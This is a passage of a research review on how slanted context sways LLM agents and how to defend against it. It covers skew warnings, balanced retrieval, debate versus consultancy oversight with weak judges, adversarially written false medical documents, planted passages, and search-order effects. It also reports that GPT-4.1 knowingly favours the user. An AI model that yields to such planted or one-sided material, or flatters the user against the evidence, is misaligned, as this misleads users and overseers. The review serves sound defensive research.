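| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | +1.0 | −12.5 | −7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | −0.6 | −7.4 | −17.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | +1.3 | −22.5 | −2.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | −0.1 | −11.8 | −28.3 |

(Changes are in percentage points.)

The disclaimer had almost no effect in any model, even though it directly contradicted the assumption behind the preference. The counterclaim reduced the preference in all five models, by an average of 14 points. Adding the price reduced it by an average of 12 points.

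However, the counterclaim is a poor basis for a real defence. It pushes the decision the other way without correcting the model's reasoning, and it may be untrue. Song and colleagues note that a developer would also have to know in advance which source the model avoids. Even with the counterclaim, four of the five models chose the favoured retailer between 74% and 83% of the time.

Adding the price is closer to balanced input because it supplies missing information that bears on the decision. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments on people, a general warning worked about as well as one that named the direction of the persuasion. But the specific warning did not argue for the other side, so it was more like a precise disclaimer than a counterclaim. No test covered here compared how a model responds to skew warnings with and without the direction of the skew, so it is unclear whether adding the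 direction alone would help.

### Why warnings might be weak

Han and colleagues suggest that their smaller models barely responded because they follow system messages less strictly than OpenAI's models do. They did not test this explanation, and it cannot fully explain the result, because Llama 3.1 8B hardly reacted to their misinformation warning but did react to the counterclaim about the retailer, which was also in the system message.

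Khan and colleagues propose that a model's underlying trust in some outlets overrides the instruction, but they did not establish where that trust comes from. They checked whether models prefer the outlets named most often near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text, and found that the counts did not match the preferences. For example, Fox News ranked low despite a high count, and CNN and the BBC ranked high with low counts.

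Huang and colleagues swapped parts of a model's internal activity between runs to see which parts affected the answer. They concluded that anchoring acts mainly in the early layers, and suggested that a more balanced context might dilute it. This is consistent with the success of balanced documents in the retrieval experiments, but Huang and colleagues did not test it on anchoring.

A warning that only points out a report's limitations is also unlikely to help if models already notice those limitations and rely on the report anyway. Zheng and colleagues examined 48 written reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B. In all 48, the model used the unrelated report to support its recommendation, and in 25 it did so after acknowledging a limitation. In a decision about whether to publish after one proofread, for example, it noted that the report showed a correlation and not a strict rule, then treated the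 report as a reason to publish. In another trace, it invented a connection by asserting that the arts centre belonged to the same system as the organisations in the report. These traces were not a random sample, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its choice.

The best-supported explanation is that a warning takes away one reason without supplying another. In the retailer experiment, the most direct test of this, denying the assumption about price did nothing, while supplying the price helped every model. The retrieval results also support it, since adding documents from the missing side did far more than asking the model to weigh both sides. Neither experiment shows whether a model could supply the missing reason itself. A test modelled on the rating question in the legal experiments would use a skew warning that also asks the model to write out the best case for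 the missing side before it decides.

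## Showing both sides when one answer is correct

Adding documents from the missing side made answers more neutral in the retrieval experiments, but testing whether it also makes them more accurate requires questions with known answers. Many such tests come from research on how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In these tests, a judge, either a person or a weaker model, chooses between two answers after hearing from one or two stronger models. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, while in a consultancy, one model argues for a single answer and the judge can usually question it.

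Consultancy resembles one-sided context and debate resembles balanced input, except that debaters can reply to each other and retrieved documents cannot.

### One advocate or two

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked a judge questions about science-fiction stories that only the advocates could read. Advocates could quote the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. Debate and consultancy had the same 900-word limit, so debate had no advantage in length. The consultant argued for the right answer in half the runs and the wrong one in the rest.

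| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, judges became less accurate in consultancies and more accurate in debates. Persuasive debaters improved more when defending the right answer than when defending the wrong one. But this depended on the verified quotations. Khan, Hughes and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right.

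Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate again beat consultancy throughout, but it compared much less well with having the judge answer alone. On text questions where the advocates had no article hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear gain, and the weakest and strongest judges did better without it. When there was an article, judges did best by reading it themselves.

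Much of debate's lead over consultancy therefore comes from the harm done by a consultant who is wrong half the time. When Kenton and colleagues counted only the runs in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, it was right on 88% of questions that came with an article. Judges were then more accurate on those questions with consultancy than with the equivalent form of debate, but they rarely noticed when the consultant was wrong.

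The results in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) can be used to estimate how often a single advocate must be wrong before hearing both sides is better. In the study, 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, in which they heard a single advocate, left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). With the subgroups combined, people were right about 84% of the time after hearing a correct advocate and 37% after an incorrect one. On those figures, a single advocate who was right 70% of the time would do as well as a debate, and a more reliable one would do better. This estimate assumes that people's trust in the advocate would not change with its reliability.

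Debate mainly helped people keep answers that were already right. People with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates.

### Judges who already have a view

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the advocate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The debate group happened to start below chance, which gave it more room to improve. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, which are too small to rule out random variation as the cause of the difference between the final scores.

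The results for model judges varied widely.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |

Most of these models started with mainly correct answers, so there were more correct answers for the wrong side's arguments to overturn than errors for the right side's arguments to fix. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, ended with accuracy close to chance.

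In another condition, Carro and colleagues gave each judge a true or false belief about the general topic in its system prompt. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 became more accurate when the belief was true (91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate when it was false (13.1% to 8.1%). It seems to have found support in the debate for whatever it had been told to believe. A single consultant corrected more of the judges with false beliefs, raising their accuracy from 11% to 21%, but lowered the accuracy of those with true beliefs from 92% to 75%. Debate did help Gemini 2.5 Pro when its belief was false, raising its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%. A belief assigned in a prompt may be harder to shift than an ordinary mistake, because a model that holds on to it is partly following instructions.

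*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a form of debate in which one model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, judges checked less once a critic was present, and debate had no measurable effect. The paper suggests that debate needs both a critic with this advantage and a judge that checks the critic's claims, but five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

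Rebuttals made no measurable difference in that experiment, and a single critique provided most of the benefit. This is encouraging for balanced documents, which cannot rebut each other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) is less encouraging. In the condition closer to a balanced document set, the judge reads answers and reasoning from two advisers who do not interact. Judgments were generally better when the advisers did interact, though the separate answers did best in one set of conditions. A cooperative exchange aimed at resolving the disagreement beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions, and weak judges benefited from it most.

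### Equal numbers of sound and unsound documents

The biomedical experiment in *When Evidence Conflicts* tests balanced input more directly, because the models read web documents instead of arguments written for a judge. Each of its 920 yes-or-no health questions came with one document supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. The table shows average results across six open-weight models.

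| What the models read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.4% |
| Correct document | 91.6% |
| Incorrect document | 42.5% |
| Both, correct one first | 82.5% |
| Both, incorrect one first | 71.4% |

The balanced pair gave 77.0%, averaged over the two orders. That is far better than giving the incorrect document alone, but worse than giving no document. It is also better than giving a single document picked at random, which would give 67.0%. A selector that supplied one document would again have to pick the correct one more than about 70% of the time to do better than always supplying both.

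Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested more persuasive falsehoods in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*. GPT-4.1 answered questions about medical treatments after reading documents that a language model had written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer. The figures below are for general health questions whose wording already favoured the correct answer.

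| What GPT-4.1 read | Answers that matched the medical evidence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.5% |
| One false document | 1.7% |
| One false and one sound document | 39.1% or 45.0%, depending on order |
| Eight false passages and two sound ones | 4.35% |
| Eight sound passages and two false ones | 100% |

Showing the model equal numbers of accurate and misleading pages undid less than half of the damage. Misleading pages written by people did less harm, and the model still gave correct answers 50.9% of the time when it read only one such page. GPT-4.1 was also less easily misled by false claims about COVID-19, perhaps because its developers had trained it more heavily on that subject.

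Neither experiment measured how often models hedge on a settled fact after reading both sides. *When Evidence Conflicts* allowed only yes-or-no answers. Adding the incorrect document to the correct one lowered the models' average confidence by 5 to 6 percentage points, which is at most an indirect sign of hedging. Amirshahi and colleagues allowed written answers but scored only whether the stance was correct, so their scores do not show how many of the answers not scored as correct were hedged.

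Models do not necessarily hedge under other kinds of pressure. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), none of three models began treating both sides as equal when a user expressed scepticism about science, and one, a Llama model, asserted the scientific consensus more strongly. But the pressure came from the user's attitude, not from a document making the opposing case.

Some evaluation methods could encourage hedging. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) breaks an answer into separate claims and counts how many have both supporting and contradicting documents. A lower score is better, and a model can lower it by acknowledging the disagreement. This is useful when an answer leaves out a real exception, such as people who cannot have a vaccine because of an allergy. But the score does not depend on which documents are right. One of the paper's test sets includes planted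 passages that name Joe Biden as the author of Barack Obama's *Dreams From My Father*, and an answer that named Obama without acknowledging the disagreement would count as conflicted.

### Reviews that should not affect the choice

Balancing documents for and against an option assumes that the two kinds push the decision in opposite directions, but Zheng and colleagues found a case where they did not. In 24 shopping tasks, five open-weight models had to choose the cheapest product that met every listed requirement. The wrong product failed a requirement in half the tasks, and met them all but cost more in the other half. Before choosing, the model read reviews of one product's packaging, appearance or other features that the requirements did not mention.

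In the main test, reviews that praised the wrong product or criticised the right one raised the average probability of choosing the wrong product from 9.09% to 19.91%. The increase was larger when the wrong product failed a requirement (13.5 percentage points) than when it only cost more (8.1 points).

| Product reviewed | Change in wrong choices after praise | Change in wrong choices after criticism |
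|---|---|---|
| Wrong product | +19.24 points | +17.10 points |
| Right product | +0.15 points | +2.40 points |

Criticising the wrong product promoted it almost as much as praising it. A system that balanced reviews by stance might pair praise of the wrong product's packaging with criticism of the same packaging. Zheng and colleagues did not test that combination, but the criticism may not cancel the praise, since each made the model more likely to choose the product.

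Including reviews of both products might work better if the effect comes from mentioning only one of them. There is little direct evidence for this, because praising the right product did not reduce wrong choices. A simpler remedy is to remove reviews that are irrelevant to the requirements, then balance the rest.

Filling a gap in a quota with unrelated text may also do harm. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues gave the same models passages about everyday activities before asking them to accept or reject statements about wind energy. The passages raised acceptance of false statements by 14.22 points more than acceptance of true ones. Part of that difference may be because the models already accepted about 89% of the true statements, which left less room for an increase.

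### Equal shares or shares that follow the evidence

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of bias in journalism, describes false balance, or equal treatment of unequal cases, as a good principle applied in the wrong place. Presenting both sides suits opinions and interpretations, but it misleads readers about facts they could verify. A fixed quota creates false balance whenever the evidence is lopsided.

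The case for equal shares is strongest when nobody knows whether the selector is reliable. Amirshahi and colleagues also let an ordinary ranking system choose ten passages from a mixture of sound, harmful and machine-written false ones. The machine-written falsehoods took more than nine of the ten places on average, and GPT-4.1 correctly answered at most 17.3% of the general health questions. Giving each side space in proportion to those search results would have let the attacker set the shares. Equal space also gives the correct side a chance to win on its merits. In experiments by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, and by Kenton and colleagues, debaters were generally more persuasive when they argued for the right answer.

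That advantage is of little use to readers who cannot check the claims, and the case for following the evidence is stronger for them. When given eight sound passages and two false ones, GPT-4.1 answered every general health question correctly unless the user's wording assumed the wrong answer. With one document on each side, it was right less than half the time. However, each side's share would need to reflect the quality of its evidence rather than the number of documents.

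Someone therefore has to decide whether a question has one correct answer before the agent reads anything. For medicine, a developer could rely on published clinical guidelines, but many questions have no equivalent. A model could decide instead. The labelling rules in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) distinguish conflicting opinions from outdated information and misinformation. They allow the misinformation label only when the retrieved documents clearly show that one claim is false or misleading. This rule would fail if the retriever returned mostly false documents, and a quota could hide the evidence needed to apply it.

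Another approach is to use a critic that is free to agree, as Elasky and colleagues do. The judge then hears an objection only when the critic finds something wrong, so a settled question need not produce an artificial dispute. The critic must be better than the judge at recognising errors, and a developer can measure that only on questions with known answers.

A model could also decide which side is right and show the agent only that side. By the estimates above, it would have to be right more than about 70% of the time to improve on showing both. The six models in *When Evidence Conflicts* were right more often than that without reading anything, but if a model's own answer determined what it read, it would see no evidence against its mistakes.

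Many practical questions also combine facts with values. An agent advising on office policy might consider whether output fell after a firm ordered its staff back to the office, and how much output is worth giving up for shorter commutes. It may need documents in proportion to the evidence on the factual question, and equal space for each side on the question of values.

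## Frontier models and agents that gather their own material

Most tests of warnings and balanced input used models small enough for researchers to run themselves, and the researchers chose all the material in advance. Companies often build agents on larger commercial models, and many of those agents run their own searches. Two 2026 studies measured how much one-sided text sways large commercial models and got very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

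### One model, two results

In the October version of the feed study, *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, Usman (2026) put the six workplace questions to OpenAI's Codex agents running on three versions of GPT-5.6, named Sol, Terra and Luna. Each version answered 20 times with nothing to read and 20 times after reading each of four one-sided sets of short documents: five or 45 favouring the office, and five or 45 favouring remote work.

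After correction for multiple tests, the longer sets had no statistically significant effect in any of the three models on any of the six questions. The largest of the 18 effects was −0.40 on the 0 to 2 scale, in both Sol and Luna, on whether attendance should count in performance reviews.

Zheng and colleagues gave Sol, Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 the same workplace decisions they had used to test their reminder. A single report about events at other organisations reversed the models' usual choice.

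| Less cautious choices | Nothing to read | After negative report | After positive report | Directional gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 0.5% | 67.5% | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.7% | 6.7% | 78.7% | 72.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.8% | 0.7% | 82.7% | 82.0 |
| Average of five open-weight models | 42.7% | 28.6% | 64.2% | 35.6 |

Negative reports moved Sol by −49.93 points and Claude Opus 4.7 by −40.07, and positive reports moved Claude by +41.96. The commercial models were about twice as easy to steer on these tasks as the open-weight ones, so greater capability did not protect them.

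The Codex result, in which none of 18 effects was significant after correction, is weaker evidence of resistance than it appears. With 20 pairs of runs and a correction for 18 tests, an effect could reach significance only if at least ten pairs moved, all in the same direction. Even if each of the ten moved by only one step, the effect would be −0.50. Sol's effect of −0.40 had an uncorrected p-value of about 0.008, and all 13 nonzero effects were in the selector's direction.

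They were still small, averaging −0.09, compared with −0.60 for the seven open-weight models that read a fixed set of 45 documents. The small sample explains why nothing was statistically significant, but not why Sol barely moved in one study and shifted by 67 points in the other.

Sets of five documents had more effect on the Codex agents than sets of 45. The shorter sets moved Sol by an average of 0.33 of a step and Luna by 0.68, compared with 0.08 and 0.17 for the longer sets. The longer sets included ten neutral documents, which may have diluted the slant. The models may also have treated a long, nearly unanimous set as a sign that the documents had been selected, as the ideal reader in the probability example does. Usman tested neither explanation.

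### What could explain the clash

| | Usman | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Six about office and remote work | 24 about everyday procedures |
| Material | 5 or 45 short posts on the topic | One report of about 300 words on events elsewhere |
| Options | Three, in a fixed order | Two, in both orders |
| Reasoning | Low effort | None |
| Set-up | Codex harness, six decisions in one reply | Direct request to the model, one decision, at most 32 tokens of output |
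| Sample per model and condition | 20 runs | 2,880 answers (2,760 for Claude) |

The middle option may well be the explanation. On four of the six questions, Sol gave the same answer after the office set and the remote set in all 20 pairs, as it would if it always chose the compromise. A model with only two options has to pick a side, so a small influence can decide its answer.

Familiarity with the subject may also matter. A large model's training data probably covers most arguments about remote work, so two sentences praising office collaboration add little. The model has much less information about whether one arts centre's new way of folding greeting cards will work, so the report's description of how new procedures turned out elsewhere may add more.

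The reasoning settings differed too. Low reasoning effort gave the Codex agents some opportunity to discount what they had read, while the models in the other study had to answer at once. But in the one direct test of reasoning on these tasks, turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode made it more responsive to positive reports. Reasoning may affect OpenAI's models differently.

The Codex harness adds its own instructions, and Usman could not separate their effects from the model's behaviour. Asking for all six decisions in one reply may also have encouraged a consistent set of compromises. The open-weight models answered each question separately, and this difference in format confounds their comparison with Codex.

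The most useful next test would be to run the 24 everyday decisions through Codex with Usman's settings. If the reports still moved Sol by tens of points, the difference would come from the questions, the options or the material, and the next step would be to remove the hybrid option from the office questions. If the effect disappeared, researchers could repeat the test by direct request, once with no reasoning and once with low effort, to separate the effect of reasoning from that of the harness.

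Neither study tried a defence on these commercial models. The best evidence about balanced input on a large commercial model is still Yang and colleagues' test of a quota on Claude Opus 4.8.

### Text that arrives as a tool result

In most of these experiments, the one-sided text was in a user's message. An agent in practical use usually gets it from a tool, such as a search engine, and the software labels it as a tool result. A model might give such text less weight because the user did not write it.

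Zheng and colleagues gave their five open-weight models the same reports either as user messages or as replies to a tool call. With tool replies, four of the five still became more cautious after negative reports and less cautious after positive ones, but the directional gap, which is the sum of the two shifts, shrank considerably in most models.

| Directional gap, in points | Report in a user message | Report as a tool result |
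|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 37.0 | 37.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 52.9 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.7 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 51.3 | 13.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.3 | 16.4 |

The average gap fell from 50 points to 19, a larger reduction than with either reminder. Mistral's gap vanished because the model became less cautious by about 13 or 14 points after both kinds of report. The text still changed its decisions, but the change did not follow the text's slant.

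The comparison was exploratory and used a single answer format. The tool version also changed the order of the messages and added a scripted tool call, so these changes, rather than the label, may have reduced the gap. Even so, experiments that put documents in a user's message may overstate how much the same documents would influence an agent that finds them with a tool.

### Agents that choose their own reading

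Geng and colleagues compared having models read assigned texts with having them do their own research. For the research, models used Open Deep Research, a public agent that searches the web, takes notes and writes a report. They researched 14 political and historical figures and their publications, half leaning conservative and half progressive. Before and after, the models answered 51 political survey questions and completed tasks in which the choice of tool implied a political position.

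| Model | Stated positions changed: set reading | Stated positions changed: own research | Tool choices changed: set reading | Tool choices changed: own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
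| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

In every case, the models' stated positions changed less after their own research than after set reading. Geng and colleagues attribute this to research agents keeping short excerpts and summaries, whereas set reading put much longer texts in the context. But the models' tool choices changed almost as much as after set reading. A developer who checked GPT-5 only by asking for its opinions would have found a change of 1.7% and missed the 9.9% change in what it did. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

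The same researchers also tried to find out which sentences caused the shifts, using three conservative works, three progressive ones and ten survey questions. After the conservative works, Grok 4 changed its stated position in 90% of cases. When the researchers blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences closest in meaning to the question, it still changed position in 83% to 90% of cases. This is a problem for methods that balance input by labelling each document as for or against a proposition. The general outlook of a long text can shift a model's position, but a classifier looking for a stance on the question might label that text neutral.

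Earlier text can also affect how much an agent looks up. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) had agents, mostly running on the small model GPT-4.1-nano, state a view on a controversial subject. Each agent then read an argument against that view, had a neutral exchange of the same length, or skipped this step. It then researched an unrelated topic, such as how to help a friend quit smoking.

Agents spent 56% longer on web research after the persuasive exchange than after the neutral one (an average of 96 seconds, compared with 61) and visited 16.3% more websites. But agents that went straight to work averaged 83 seconds and visited about as many websites as agents did after the persuasive exchange, so the neutral exchange may have cut research short, with persuasion adding little. Agents that had kept their original view showed much the same pattern as those that had changed it.

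Jeong and colleagues got a clearer result from a simpler version, in which they inserted a statement of belief, disbelief or neutrality about the unrelated subject just before the task. Agents given a statement of belief averaged 3.18 searches, compared with 4.35 after a neutral statement and 4.42 after one of disbelief. They also opened fewer pages. These experiments measured the amount of research, not its slant, but an agent that stops early has fewer chances to find opposing evidence.

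### How the first results shape the next search

When an agent runs several searches, it writes each query after reading the results of the previous one. If the first results favour office work, the agent may next search for "benefits of office collaboration", which returns more results favouring office work. It can then stop searching because all the results agree.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured part of this process with the Open Deep Research agent. On 36 contested questions, the agent searched the same collection twice, with supporting documents ranked first in one run and opposing documents first in the other. Repeating this three times gave 108 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair began with the same query, but by the fourth search their queries had diverged in 63.9% of pairs and their sequences of selected documents in 75.0%. Some of the new queries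 may have differed only in wording, but the evidence differed substantially. After just two documents, the average stance of what the agent had read differed by 0.58 between the two runs, on a scale from −1 to +1.

The proposed remedy is an audit that estimates the average stance of the whole collection from the few documents an agent opened. It predicts every document's stance in advance, then corrects the prediction using the recorded probability that the agent would open each one. Averaging the opened documents gave an error of 0.573. The predictions alone reduced it to 0.240, and the correction reduced it further to 0.229. The method needs a known collection and a record of those probabilities, which an agent searching the open web does not normally have.

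Even when the first page of search results is balanced, the order of the results can sway an agent. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models on questions about invented people and events, so the models could not answer from memory. The first page always held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, nine models adopted that answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The increase was 45.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26 for Claude Opus 5. The result for the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, was unclear because some responses were missing.

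When the same models received all the evidence at once, its order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. One reason may be that the full set contained three documents supporting the right answer and two supporting the wrong one. The searching agents had only three actions, enough to search once and open two documents. If an agent opened one document from each side, its evidence was evenly split, and whichever document came first could decide the answer.

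Xiao and Yu then tested what happens when an agent starts with a mistaken idea. The user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. The collection contained equal numbers of documents for each of the two answers. Accuracy fell by 42 points for Sol and 43.5 for Luna, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

Sol's failure came from its searches. When the user suggested a wrong answer, documents supporting the right one appeared in its results 41 percentage points less often than when the user suggested nothing. In the 66 of 200 runs where Sol opened such a document, it never adopted the user's answer. An instruction to weigh the evidence fairly would not help a model that fails this way, because the evidence it needs is not in its context. Other models, including MiniMax M2.5, often gave the user's wrong answer even after opening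 a document that contradicted it. The search tool matched keywords, so including the suggested name in a query favoured documents that mentioned it. A search engine that matches meaning might produce a smaller effect.

Agents that can search can easily look for the other side, which a model with fixed documents cannot do. Xiao and Yu tried instructing agents either to open at least one source for each answer they had seen or to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis". Sol and Luna became more accurate as they found or opened more of the contrary documents. For Qwen3-Next, the first instruction barely changed accuracy, but the second raised it by 23 points.

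The second instruction also raised the accuracy of GLM-5 by 30.1 points, although the model opened hardly any more contrary documents than before. MiniMax M2.5 opened more of them and became 10.5 points less accurate. These tests were exploratory, and the documents were only about 17 words long. The results suggest that developers should check where an agent goes wrong before choosing an instruction, and measure accuracy as well as whether the agent read both sides.

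### What AI search systems surface

Audits of real search systems suggest that agents often start from a narrow selection of sources. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked three AI systems for the latest news on 24 topics every day for a week in May 2025 and compared the results with Google News.

| System | Different websites over the week | Average outlets per topic | Political leaning compared with Google News |
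|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 291 | 19.8 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 157 | 13.1 | Further right |
| GPT-4o mini | 127 | 11.1 | Further right |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 117 | 15.2 | Slightly further left |

(Gemini's lower number of outlets per topic was not a statistically significant difference.)

The selection was also stable when Minici and colleagues repeated requests to GPT-4o mini, with a median overlap of 80% between the sets of links. Telling the systems that the reader was left-wing or right-wing did not significantly change the overall pattern. Commercial ties may play a part, since GPT-4o mini ranked outlets with OpenAI partnerships higher than the other systems did and gave them more space. All three models are now old, so current systems may select differently.

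Other audits found leanings in both directions. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025), each search engine cited websites that leaned left on average, and Gemini took 41% of its citations from Wikipedia. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that GPT models with search tended to cite left-leaning sources with high reliability ratings. But in the Icelandic public information service described in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, 57% of the news citations that could be matched to audience data went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. The public broadcaster RÚV, the country's most widely used news source, did not appear in any of 287 answers based on web search.

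These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the audits used different baselines. A system can cite outlets to the right of Google News and still lean left on an absolute scale. A skew warning that named a direction would therefore need a separate check for each system and subject, and might still be wrong for a particular question.

Outlet ratings are also a crude measure of one-sided context. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) had political ratings for only 18.7% of the websites cited in Google's AI summaries and 20.8% of those in ordinary results. An outlet's politics may also be a poor guide to whether its articles on a specific question, such as office attendance, all argue the same way.

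None of these audits or experiments tested whether a skew warning or balanced input improves the decisions of an agent doing real work for its users. The Icelandic service comes closest to ordinary use, but its evaluation measured coverage and sources, not a defence's effect on decisions.

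## Separating the decision from the reading, and retraining

With both balanced input and skew warnings, the same model reads the slanted material and makes the decision. A developer could instead give the decision to a model that has not read the material, or retrain the original model so that such material has less undue influence on it.

### Asking a copy that has not seen the detail

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested the first approach on decisions about people. They adapted 65 yes-or-no cases from an existing dataset, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender to make 520 prompts. They also wrote a blind version of each case that left out both details and called the person "they". The models were GPT-4.1 and the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B.

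They measured the answers in logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so 0 means a 50% chance of "yes", and each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. One logit is a 73% chance of "yes", and 3.85 logits is a 98% chance. The table shows how far the answers were, on average, from those the same model gave to the blind versions.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
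|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Question about what it would have decided without knowing | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redacted rewrite added after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups, but every one of them moved the answers further from the blind ones. One reason is that the instructions changed how readily the models said "yes" to anyone, much as the reminder to think critically made models more cautious about everything. The distances don't show how many decisions flipped, since a move from 5 to 9 logits raises the chance of "yes" only from 99.3% to 99.99%.

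The redacted rewrite matters most for agents. Christian and Mazor put a redacted version of the case into the conversation and told the model to imagine it had never seen the original. Differences between groups were no longer statistically detectable, but the answers were still far from the blind ones. If an agent writes itself a neutral summary of a feed and both remain in its context, the feed may therefore still influence it.

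Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for querying a fresh copy of themselves. The model writes a prompt that leaves out the detail, and the copy answers it without seeing the rest of the conversation. The answer comes back as a tool result, so the first model no longer has to guess what it would have said without the detail. The first model then makes the final decision.

The models often failed to use the tool or used it badly. GPT-4.1 called it in 24% of runs when told to ignore race and gender, and in 35% when asked what it would have decided without knowing them. Its prompts to the copy never stated the person's race or gender, but a pronoun revealed the gender in 33% of prompts under the first instruction and 18% under the second. For Qwen, the figures were 78% and 65%. Some prompts left out the question the copy was supposed to answer.

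Christian and Mazor wrote the redacted prompts themselves to find out what correct redaction could achieve. Both models then mostly adopted their copy's answer. Their decisions were closer to the blind decisions than they were with no intervention, and showed no significant bias for or against any group. This result depends on redactions that the models could not yet produce reliably.

A second experiment used 60 disputes, such as roommates arguing over cleaning. The prompt always contained both sides' accounts in full, and the only change was which side was labelled as the user's. GPT-4.1 still favoured a position by 9.34 logits more when it belonged to the user, so including both accounts did not prevent bias from the label. The fresh copy's prompt gave the parties labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q".

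GPT-4.1 followed its copy in 79% of these cases. The rate was 83% when the copy sided with the user and 76% when the copy sided with the other party. Christian and Mazor interpret the difference as GPT-4.1 knowingly favouring the user. But GPT-4.1 also overrode 17% of the answers that favoured the user, so most of its overrides probably had another cause. A developer could prevent overrides by having the software treat the copy's answer as final.

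### What to remove from a feed

Deleting race from a loan prompt removes nothing the decision should depend on, but a one-sided feed may contain evidence that the decision needs. If the fresh copy reads none of the feed, it gives the unaided answer, which is right only when the feed would have looked the same whatever the truth. If it reads part of the feed, somebody has to choose that part. Christian and Mazor knew which words to delete, but a feed's skew lies in its mix of posts, not in particular words that could be removed.

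The copy could still serve as a check. If an agent recommends hybrid work after reading a feed, and its copy recommends remote-first without seeing the feed, the software could prompt the agent to identify which items justify the change. A developer could also read the copy's prompt and reply, which Christian and Mazor consider a more reliable record than a model's written reasoning. The check requires at least one more model call per decision.

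To keep the useful evidence, Zheng and colleagues propose that the system first extract the facts that bear on the user's criteria and record the source of each. A separate call would then decide in a fresh context containing only the criteria, the facts and their sources. In their shopping tasks, for example, the second call would need prices and specifications but not reviews of packaging. They have not tested the design, and they warn that extraction could omit or distort relevant facts.

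On the office question, the slant could survive extraction in several ways:

- Fifty pro-office posts contain few facts that favour remote work, so even a perfect extractor would return a one-sided list.
- The extractor is also a model that has read the feed, and the feed may influence which facts it considers relevant.
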